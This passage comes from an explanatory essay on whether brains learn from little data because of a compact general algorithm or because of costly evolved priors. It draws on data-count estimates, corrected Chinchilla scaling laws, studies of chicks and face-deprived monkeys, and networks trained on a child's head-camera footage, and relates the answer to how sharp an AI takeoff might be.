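# Why brains learn from so little: observations that would separate a compact algorithm from costly evolved priors

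## Two explanations of why brains learn from so little

People learn language from far less data than current AI systems use. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Knoche, 2026) compares these figures, which at face value differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The gap shrinks when the comparison includes what the child sees and touches, though people disagree about by how much.

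The brain may learn from so little because it runs a short, general learning procedure that nobody has yet worked out and that ordinary computers could run cheaply. Or evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers would have to spend heavily to recreate the result. If the first explanation is right, one small laboratory could discover the procedure and change the pace of AI within months, which is much less likely if the second is right.

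### What the terms mean

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach that level. A learner can have one without the other. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones, needs little data unless the thing to learn is itself very complicated, but it needs infinite computation, as a commenter under Knoche's essay pointed out. A brain that learns from few words might likewise do an enormous amount of computing on each one, so we can't tell from the word count alone how large a computer would have to be to match it.

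A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a learner in response to data. Most current AI systems use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numerical weights of an artificial neural network to reduce its errors. A prior is whatever the learner brings to a task before it sees the task's data, such as wiring, drives or earlier learning. The inborn part is the evolved prior.

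We can count how much data a prior saves. Suppose a player must find out which of 1,024 equally likely rules governs a game, and each round rules out half of the remaining candidates. That takes ten rounds. A player who already knows that the rule is one of a particular eight needs only three, using the same learning method. Anyone who didn't know about the head start would credit the quicker player with a better method. Knoche therefore holds that "sample efficiency" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the priors.

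Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to far more capable AI. It is sharp if it takes months and gradual if it takes many years.

### The compact-algorithm account

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, makes the fullest case for a compact algorithm. He argues that brains are efficient mainly because they use a short, general learning algorithm that people could find and run with little compute.

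Byrnes (revised 2026), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. That covers the cortex (the folded outer sheet involved in perception, language and planning), the striatum and the cerebellum. A region learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more than random signals would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The standard example is an artificial network that starts from random weights. The brainstem and hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same scheme as a division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

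Genes still supply the cortex's learning rule, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, but if Byrnes is right, they don't supply its content.

He also believes in cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every patch of cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Neuroscientists disagree about it. Part of his case is that the cortex changes gradually from regions with three layers to regions with six. A single learning algorithm could keep working at every step as its settings changed, but a gradual blend of two unrelated programs could not. If the algorithm is the same everywhere, the difference between a patch that handles vision and one that handles speech must come largely from what each has learned.

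Byrnes also finds it hard to see how a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify the connections of each of the about 50 billion granule cells in the adult cerebellum. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. If the fine wiring is random, an animal can make use of it only by learning.

Byrnes argues that the algorithm is simple as well as general because humans invented farming, science and rockets with a brain design that has changed little since their line split from the chimpanzees', though none of these inventions resembles a task on the savannah. He thinks a learner built on broad regularities, such as "things are often composed of other things", could conceivably get from there to quantum mechanics, but he can't see how a collection of special-purpose tricks could. He says today's language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He grants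 that the layout of the cortex, which one published map divides into 180 areas, could be fairly complicated, but thinks engineers could copy much of it from the neuroscience literature and do without some of the rest, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

The quantum mechanics argument is good evidence that the human learner is general, but weaker evidence that this generality comes from one short procedure, because a collection of many general-purpose parts would explain it equally well.

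Byrnes bases his low estimate of the computing AI needs mainly on a guess at how much computation the brain performs, not on the gap between how much data children and machines need. He explains this in a comment under Knoche's essay, where he also says he believes brains are much more sample-efficient. The same kind of guess led him, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), to think one gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level system. Showing that the data gap is mostly an illusion would therefore not affect most of his case.

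### The costly-prior account

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, starts from animals and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Critique of Pure Learning*, he argues that animals learn fast because of inborn structure, and that animal learning as such is no better than machine learning. Beavers build dams without lessons from their parents. When researchers had mice of one species raise the young of another, the young later dug burrows like those of their own species, not their foster parents'. Rat pups already have a rudimentary map of space when they first explore outside the nest, at two and a half weeks old. Explicit teaching can't account for children's learning either, because an adult who named an object every second for a whole year would supply only about 30 million labelled examples.

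A good deal of innate behaviour could sit in the brainstem rather than the cortex. Byrnes notes that mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. A beaver's dam-building is therefore compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch. So is the behaviour of the rat pups, if they learned something in the nest. Zador's better examples are the patch of human cortex that specialises in faces and the language areas, which are in much the same place from one person to the next. But Byrnes allows for systematic wiring between regions, which might be enough to make a uniform learner develop the same arrangement each time. The behavioural evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the two men are partly talking about different parts of the brain.

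Zador does not credit genes with everything. He doubts that humans learn much better than other apes, and he attributes human success to culture. Culture passes on knowledge without having to fit it into the genome, so that part of the human prior is not inborn.

Inborn structure also doesn't necessarily take much computation to recreate. The argument that it does treats evolution as an outer search, with each animal's life as a single trial, and counts the computation used across all the trials. Knoche makes this step explicitly. When people say that a teenager learns to drive in thirty hours, they leave out two decades of earlier experience and the hundreds of millions of years of selection that shaped the drives behind it. Some of the machinery, such as curiosity, may be compact enough for engineers to rediscover. Knoche expects the more finely tuned parts to require computation, whether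 engineers design them by hand, find them by evolutionary search or have a system learn them. The costly-prior account is that brains learn efficiently mainly because of structure that evolution found through a vast search and that would take a lot of computation to recreate.

There is a serious objection to using evolution's computation to estimate how much is needed to find good priors. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calculates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. In most species, everything an animal learned is lost when it dies, and selection keeps only a slight shift in the mix of inherited traits. No engineer would run a search that used billions of learning steps to make one small improvement in design. Evolution did use a great deal of computation, but that is little evidence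 of how much a more efficient search would need.

### Short to write down, hard to find

People often confuse the description length of the brain's learning system, which is the number of bits in the shortest text that would fully specify it, with its search effort, which is the computation and experiment needed to find that text.

A short program can be hard to find. The code to a combination lock may be only twenty digits long, but a thief guessing at random has 10²⁰ possibilities to try. In general, a program of L bits is one of 2^L candidates, so each extra bit doubles the work of a blind search. No real search is blind, and hints help enormously, but how much they help depends on the problem, not on the length of the answer. A telephone directory, by contrast, is very long but trivial to obtain, because anyone can copy it.

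This is why the small size of the human genome proves less than it seems to. Byrnes argues that the brain's design can't be too complicated because it has to fit in the genome. Zador starts from the same fact. Listing all the connections of a human brain would take about a petabyte, while the genome holds about a gigabyte, a million times less. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections, could in principle have each connection written into its genes. The human genome is too small for that, so it must hold compressed rules for wiring, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Both are right that the genome is small compared with the brain's wiring, but a gigabyte is still huge compared with the code for training an advanced AI, which Knoche thinks may fit in a few hundred lines. Even the fraction of the genome that bears on the brain leaves room for both a compact learning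 rule and a great deal of evolved structure.

Zador and Alex Koulakov built a small artificial version of the bottleneck. They trained a large network on a task, then fitted a much smaller "genomic" network that takes the code numbers of any two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. They used the genomic network to generate starting weights for a fresh copy of the large network, trained that copy, and repeated the cycle. On simple image-recognition tasks, they could compress the large network 100 to 1,000 times, and the fresh copy still performed well before any training. In a video game, a genomic network with 9,994 parameters encoded a large network with 3,295,915, and performance held up at compression of up to 3,600 times.

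So a short description can carry a strong prior, and finding one can take a lot of computation. Zador and Koulakov found theirs by training the large network over and over. These are toy tasks, though, and they don't show how the computation needed would grow for anything like a brain.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that engineers won't have to repeat evolution's search. He says automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are very complicated inside, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but are based on a few principles, so he thinks people should design them, as they have designed all the important ones so far. Engineers likewise designed aeroplanes without breeding generations of artificial wings. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that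 programmers write and a person's life corresponds to the training run, so programmers do the design work that evolution did.

The argument works if the description is short. If much of the brain's efficiency comes from thousands of tuned details, its learning system starts to look more like the truck recogniser, and human design loses its advantage. Language models are an awkward exception. Knoche points out that a leading model, shown one example of an unfamiliar notation, will often pick it up immediately. No programmer wrote that sample-efficient learner; gradient descent had already produced it during a very expensive training run. Byrnes acknowledges that such models learn in a sense as they process a text, but doubts that this is the right kind of learning for general intelligence.

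### One core, or twenty parts

In an online exchange, a critic put to Byrnes a view between these two accounts. The brain might run something like twenty separate innovations (the critic admitted to making up the number), each of which would make an AI somewhat smarter and might be hard to figure out. The critic reasoned that natural selection moves by small steps and can't preserve a useless part until the others evolve, so each part must have been useful when it appeared. Engineers who found a few of them would then have a partly brain-like AI, perhaps a very expensive one or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and would still have a lot of work to do.

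The history of language models looks a bit like this. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists about half a dozen landmark discoveries behind them, from neural networks in the 1950s through the transformer (the network design that most language models use) in 2017 to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Each was useful without the later ones.

But the evolutionary argument has weaknesses. One of the twenty parts could account for most of the benefit. And people who copy a finished machine needn't add the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who rebuilds a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that moves until the last piece goes in, even though the earlier engines it developed from all ran. Byrnes himself replies that a half-complete system would only do things existing AI can already do, so it would attract little notice until it was almost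 finished. That reply gets stronger as ordinary AI improves, because a new system then has to do more to stand out.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern doubts that the brain learns from so little because of a superior design, or because of the senses or the body. Gwern observes that decades of proposals for brain-like learning rules have produced none that beats backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, and that the human brain looks increasingly like a scaled-up primate brain. Gwern speculates that the answer is size. The brain has vastly more adjustable connections than current networks, and larger networks learn more from each example, so a very large network with the right training schedule might learn from as little data as people do. If so, the recipe is short and doesn't require a new kind of learner.

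Neither description length nor search cost measures how much computation it takes to run the learner once somebody has it. Knoche thinks that the core of intelligence may well be simple, but that training it would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could supply.

The table shows roughly where each view falls.

| | Cheap for engineers to find | Expensive to find |
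|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | Byrnes: one core algorithm that people can design. Gwern: familiar networks, made far larger | Knoche: simple code, with drives and learned structure that cost computation to recreate |
| **Long description** | The many-innovations view: about twenty parts, found one at a time | Zador: rich inborn structure that evolution packed into the genome |

Some of these placements are approximate. A description of twenty innovations would be much longer than that of one core and much shorter than a genome, and finding them might take a fair amount of search, so that view belongs near the centre. Zador argues more for the structure than for how much search it took to find, and is in the right-hand column because evolution searched for so long. Pope's objection is a reason to move every view to the left, but it doesn't favour either row.

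### Why a sudden breakthrough depends on the answer

In a draft report on when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra considered the possibility that training a transformative AI system takes about as much computation as a person's brain performs while they grow up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds), that comes to 10²⁴ operations, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra gave this possibility a weight of only 5 per cent, because if it were true, companies with far more money than that could already have trained such a system, and none had.

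Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, replies that people can't run an algorithm until they discover it. He assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence has a "secret sauce", an understandable learning algorithm quite unlike today's networks. On that assumption, he thinks there is a better than one in four chance that, once people understood the algorithm, training would cost less than $10 million and industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years. The world would already have far more computing power than the new method needed, which is called a hardware overhang. Byrnes has since come to expect a faster transition, with at most two years between the method looking irrelevant and AI far exceeding human ability.

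The forecast requires a learner that falls in the top left cell of the table and takes little compute to run. If the description is short but the search is long, whoever has the resources for the search will make the breakthrough. If the learner takes a lot of compute to run, an idea changes little until someone builds the machines for it, and a project of that size is easy to notice. If the learner has twenty parts that are found one by one, progress would probably come in a series of smaller jumps, unless a single part mattered more than all the others.

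Evidence for a costly prior would lower the chance of one route to fast takeoff, in which a small group finds an algorithm that needs little compute before anyone else is prepared. It would not show that takeoff will be gradual. Pope thinks a fast takeoff remains possible if AI systems contribute enough to AI research, and that route doesn't depend on discovering how the brain learns. AI researchers could also make a compute-intensive search practical.

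How much an observation should change our opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one account than under the other. If a street is always wet after rain, and street cleaners wet it on one dry morning in ten, then a wet street has a likelihood ratio of ten and multiplies the odds of rain by ten. An observation with a ratio of one changes nothing. The small genome has a ratio close to one, since Byrnes and Zador would both expect it. So does the difference, by itself, between the number of words a child hears and the number of tokens a machine is trained on, since both accounts are meant to explain it.

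## Comparing brains and machines on equal terms

A child and a language model differ in more than the number of words they take in. The child also sees and touches things, learns with a much larger network, and starts with whatever evolution supplied. A comparison on equal terms matches these factors or corrects for them, so that they can't explain any remaining gap. Nobody has matched all of them at once, but there are serious attempts at each.

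### How much a child takes in

The usual figure of 100 million words is probably too high. Knoche cites an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) that young children hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, a twelve-year-old has heard only tens of millions. The largest training sets that developers of open models have described reach 40 trillion tokens, so a model trained on one gets at least 400,000 times as much as a child, counting words alone.

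Yann LeCun argued in a 2024 lecture at Harvard that this leaves out most of what a child learns from. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which gives about 1.15 petabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes a token, is 20 terabytes, so the child has received about 57 times as much data. By age twelve, the same calculation gives about 170 times as much.

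Knoche corrects three of these assumptions. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information cells in guinea-pig retinas send, and estimated from this that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. Spread over a million fibres, that is 10 bits per fibre, where LeCun had assumed 80. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding only a fifth. And training sets have grown fourfold. With about 200 million waking seconds by age twelve, the child's visual input comes to

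10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸) seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The 40 trillion tokens hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, if a token is four characters long and each character carries about one bit that a reader couldn't have predicted. The child's total is still 15 times larger. Counting each token at its full storage size of 16 bits reduces that ratio to about 4.

These figures are very rough. Knoche removed the predictable part of the text but only some of the predictable part of the visual input. The retina compresses what it sends, but a child who spends an hour in one room sees much the same thing all hour. A commenter under the essay used a published figure of a billion bits a second for all the senses together and got an upper limit of 4 × 10¹⁷ bits for a longer childhood, more than a hundred times Knoche's total. Still, if the true number is anywhere in this range, children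 learn from fewer words than language models but not from less information.

Byrnes replies that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that need a missing sense. He recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. If so, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most about a seventh as much information as the text corpus contains, and a deafblind child of the same age less than a tenth.

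Knoche, however, guesses that hearing, touch and the sense of body position might together add as much as vision does. If so, a blind child would still be ahead of the language model by a factor of about 15. The two guesses differ a hundredfold, and no one in the discussion resolves the difference.

Even if Knoche's guess is right, the argument shows that people can do without the visual stream. Blindness from birth is a cleaner case than deafblindness, because some deafblind people could see and hear early in life. Helen Keller, for example, could do both until she was 19 months old. Byrnes also points out that a fair count would include the pictures frontier models train on as well as the text.

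The kind of input may matter more than the amount. Another commenter notes that people largely choose what to attend to and get corrected on their own mistakes, whereas a language model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next. A blind child who reaches for a cup, for example, is choosing what to learn about. But this doesn't help much in deciding between a compact algorithm and evolved priors, since either could explain how a deafblind child learns from so little input.

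### Games without the usual clues

Adults bring everything they have learned to each new task, so comparing a person with an untrained network is unfair. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to remove that advantage in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*.

The researchers first had people play a small game, without instructions or a score, in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers redrew the same game with meaningless textures, another forty people took two minutes and 6,500 presses. An artificial agent that learned by trial and error, with a built-in reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million presses for either version. The redrawing alone cut the human advantage in key presses from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

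The main experiment used a bigger game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. Each version had 120 new players.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Whole screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
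| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 |
| The same textures, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All the clues about objects removed together | 20 |

In the last version, the average player died 40 times, up from 3.3, and wandered almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the twenty-minute average may understate how long a typical player would need.

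To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave an agent similar versions of the small game. Removing most of the clues made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, a design that treats similar patches of an image in the same way wherever they appear. That assumption is itself a prior that engineers built in.

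People kept an advantage of more than sixtyfold over the agent after losing the visual clues. At roughly 3,000 presses a minute, their twenty minutes of play came to about 60,000 presses. The agent needed 4 million for a much easier game, and the larger game was beyond the agents of the time. But people still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow moves you left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also scrambled gravity and the keys, they struggled badly themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The sixtyfold advantage could come from a better learning algorithm or from the priors people still had.

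The experiment also can't separate inborn priors from learned ones, such as the knowledge that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that the clues that mattered most correspond to what infants grasp first. Babies have some notion of an object by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. Even the earliest of this knowledge may still be learned, because a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things. Both accounts predict that an adult who loses twenty years of expectations will play badly, so the result has a likelihood ratio close to one.

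Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, rewards were hidden in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with a company's billions of miles, but he thinks the teenager would win a fair contest too. In that contest, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get thirty hours in a car. He argues that if any existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than companies' current methods. Knoche gives about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive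 as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is much longer than thirty hours, but the system would start without the teenager's years of earlier experience.

### A larger network

Knoche thinks nobody has trained a car this way partly because the resulting network wouldn't fit in the car's computer. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) at four bits each. The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is more than 4,000 times the size of the largest network the car's computer can hold, and 15 times the size of the largest language models, which are rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters.

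It is uncertain how many model parameters one synapse is equivalent to. One group of researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, so a synapse may be equivalent to more than one parameter. Byrnes doubts this. He points out that engineers describe a real transistor with a 22-parameter model, even though a computer only needs the transistor to act as an on-off switch.

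Larger networks do need less data to reach a given level of performance, and a formula exists for how much less. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted what people now call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

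The constants they published for it were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original graphs and found that the published formula didn't fit them. Hoffmann's group had rounded the exponents too heavily, and their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected law is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

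The model that gave the law its name has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.974, including a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752. If the network were infinitely large, the size penalty would disappear, and the data penalty could grow to 0.1567 without making the loss any worse. Solving 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.1567 gives D of about 0.19 trillion tokens, so unlimited size cuts the data needed by a factor of only about seven. A network with 150 trillion parameters achieves nearly all of that reduction, needing about 0.21 trillion tokens.

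A similar saving applies whenever developers divide a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way. The ratio of the size penalty to the data penalty is then b/a, whatever the budget, so the saving from unlimited size is (1 + b/a)^(1/b), or about seven. The uncorrected constants give about five for the model in the example.

A sevenfold reduction in training data still leaves 0.19 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times a child's 100 million words. Under the scaling law, even an infinitely large network trained on just 100 million tokens would have a loss of about 4.3. Its uncertainty about the next token would be equivalent to choosing among some 70 equally likely candidates, compared with about 7 for the original model.

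All this assumes that the law holds for anything like a brain, and it may not. Hoffmann's group trained networks of up to about 16 billion parameters on at least 5 billion tokens, with little repetition of data, whereas a brain has over a million synapses for every word a child hears. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the law failed for them. Those runs had the least data for their size, and their losses were unusually high for reasons nobody has established. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann's advice on how to divide a computing budget, but that advice concerns networks whose size and training data are well balanced.

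Recent work on unbalanced ones makes size look less helpful still. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, working at Meta, found that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors where a network is very large for its data or very small for it. They replaced it with

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

and on their two main sets of training runs k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. The old law is the case where k is 1. On three large runs that Videau and colleagues had held back as a test, the average error in the predicted loss fell from 5.2 per cent to 0.7. When k is below 1, extra parameters reduce the loss by less if data is scarce. With their constants, unlimited size saves the 70-billion-parameter model a factor of roughly two to five, depending on which runs they used for the fit.

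Knoche notes that four passes through a text are almost as good as four times as much text. Perhaps the brain gets a similar benefit by replaying its experiences. Byrnes objects that a person replaying yesterday's conversation has mostly stopped paying attention to the present, so replay takes the place of fresh data instead of adding to it. He also thinks imagined practice should count. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, trained on 40 million games against itself, and Byrnes would still care about that number even if all but 100 of them could have taken place "in its head". Another commenter wondered whether people run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible.

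Gwern's suggestion that size alone explains the brain's efficiency therefore requires very large networks to depart from the known curves. They might, since Gwern has a different training schedule in mind. Even then, the method would need an enormous machine, whereas Byrnes expects a single graphics card to be enough.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Comparing a newborn animal with an untrained machine avoids the problem of prior learning. Chicks suit this well because they can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent, so a researcher can control everything they ever see.

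One test is to give a newborn animal's input to a generic network, meaning one that starts from random weights and has no built-in knowledge of objects. The network should do worse than the animal under both accounts, because it lacks the inborn structure on the evolved-prior account and has the wrong learning rule on the compact-algorithm account. Failure alone therefore does little to distinguish them. We could learn much more from finding what fixes the failure, which might be one short rule or a great many inborn details. If the network succeeds, neither explanation is needed for that task.

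Justin Wood, of Indiana University, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that swung back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, which is called imprinting, and stand near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen, often from a new angle, and a strange object on the other. The strange object was often a closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen before, but the chicks still chose the familiar object from all the new angles.

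In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), Lee, Gujarathi and Wood trained convolutional networks on images from a camera moving through a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber. They report that the networks solved the same recognition task as the chicks, and so were not more "data hungry" than the chicks.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) repeated the test with transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks (*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*). They trained the transformers on 80,000 images from each version of the chamber, a little over two hours of viewing. The transformers received no labels and learned by treating views within 300 milliseconds of each other as views of the same thing. The transformers did as well as the chicks or better, though a very small network did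 worse. Untrained networks performed worst, and performance improved steadily as the number of images rose, so the ability came from learning.

However, Pandey, Wood and Wood had to add a simple classifier to find out what a network had learned, and they trained it on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from eleven of the twelve ranges of angles, which is help that no chick had. With a classifier that needed no labels, the result was better than chance, which is a much weaker claim than matching a chick.

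The study also did not match the number of images the chicks and the networks saw. It cites an estimate that an animal's visual system learns from a new image every tenth of a second, or 430,000 images on a chick's first day if it sleeps half the time. That is about 3 million images over a week. The networks went through their 80,000 images a hundred times, for a total of 8 million. The two totals are fairly close, although the networks saw far fewer different images.

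In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) used five other training methods and initially only 10,000 images per chamber. Their networks also learned to recognise the object. Those that learned from the order of the images tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks, which is better evidence of similar learning than an equal score would be.

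Machines did much worse than chicks when they had to learn the whole task. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 artificial agents into the virtual chambers. Each had to learn to see, move about and prefer being near the object, without a classifier. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the agents did. From new angles, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised the object, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Another 21 per cent of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the images they had trained on.

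The gap is large even though the terms were nearly equal, but it may not reflect a difference in learning ability. Pak and colleagues rewarded the agents for seeing something new, while imprinting draws a chick towards what it already knows. The agents' visual networks were also small, with only two convolutional layers. A better drive and a larger network might close much of the gap. An engineer can write a simple drive in a few lines of code.

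Samantha Wood (2026), a co-author of several of these studies, now argues that perception and thinking can emerge when a general-purpose network learns inside a specialised body. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) takes a step in that direction by giving networks artificial retinas modelled on real ones. Engineers can copy eyes and bodies without repeating the evolutionary search that produced them.

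### What chicks refuse to learn

The best evidence for an inborn prior comes from the same laboratory. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, first raised eight chicks without letting them see one thing pass behind another. When their object moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near that screen.

Next the researchers raised four chicks in a world where the object went behind one screen and always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times in four days and never saw the object come back out from behind the same screen. The rule was consistent, so a good general-purpose learner should have learned it. In the test, all four chicks went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

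The sample was small, but the effect was strong in every animal. The chick must have some knowledge of objects, or something that works like it, before it has seen any. We can't tell from this how hard that knowledge would be to recreate. Wood and colleagues suggest that the chick acquires it in the egg. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retinas, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, rather like an object. If the brain also strengthens connections between neurons that fire one after another, the waves could teach it that things persist, and a very short set of instructions would be enough to produce a powerful prior.

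In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* (2024), Byrnes suggests instead that no learning is involved. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region called the optic tectum in birds, turns an animal's head towards anything interesting. If it also keeps an estimate of where something worth approaching might be, and moves that estimate along with what the animal sees, the chick will go to the right screen whatever the rest of its brain has learned. If his hunch is right, the prior is in the brainstem, outside the regions that he thinks learn from scratch.

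A newborn's vision is far from complete, and experience does matter in other ways. Chicks that grow up with an object that visibly jumps from place to place are worse at object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

### Monkeys without faces

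Zador gives the example of a patch of human cortex that specialises in faces. An animal that has never seen a face should still have such a patch if evolution supplied it ready-made, but not if the cortex learns from scratch.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (Arcaro, Schade, Livingstone and colleagues, 2017) describes three monkeys raised by hand by staff who wore welding masks. Brain scans later showed patches that responded to other things, such as hands, but no normal face patches. Unlike ordinary monkeys, these three didn't look at faces more than at other things. The broad map of the visual field in their brains was normal. The paper proposes that this inborn map determines where patches can form, and that patches come to respond to whatever the animal spends its time looking at.

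Two other findings complicate this. *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) found that monkeys that had gone 6 to 24 months without seeing a face still preferred looking at faces. Murty and colleagues (2020), whom Zador cites, found that the usual face area responded in people blind from birth when they felt model faces with their hands. The area's location evidently doesn't depend on what someone has seen. But a region with the right inborn connections, which Byrnes allows for, might come to specialise in faces through touch. The absence of face patches in Arcaro's monkeys is harder to explain if the patches are present at birth, unless they disappear without use.

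### Through a child's eyes

Researchers can't control what a child sees and hears, but they can record some of it. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained a generic network to match the images with what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings, the network chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

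That was about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours in the period, and the network had no built-in knowledge of objects or words. So a learner can pick up the meanings of some common nouns from very little experience without an unusual algorithm or a rich inborn prior. But a two-year-old does much more than choose among four pictures. The network couldn't hold a conversation or put words together in new ways.

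In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child's perspective, without the speech. On average, the best networks reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, over a million photographs that people had sorted into categories. Pandey, Lee and colleagues cite other networks trained on children's video whose internal activity predicts activity in several visual areas of the brain.

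Like the chick experiments, these results make learning to see somewhat less mysterious. For naming and recognising objects, a newborn's experience is richer than it seemed, and ordinary networks can learn from it. The experiments don't show this for grammar, driving or science. They also leave out the child's constant choice of where to look. The child was making those choices during the recording, but the network receives it in whatever order the researchers choose.

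## A small laboratory matching large ones on little compute

Nobody has built a network that learns language, driving and science from a child's experience. Byrnes expects somebody to do it on very cheap hardware, and he has given numerical estimates, so we can say in advance what results would support his prediction.

### The prediction in numbers

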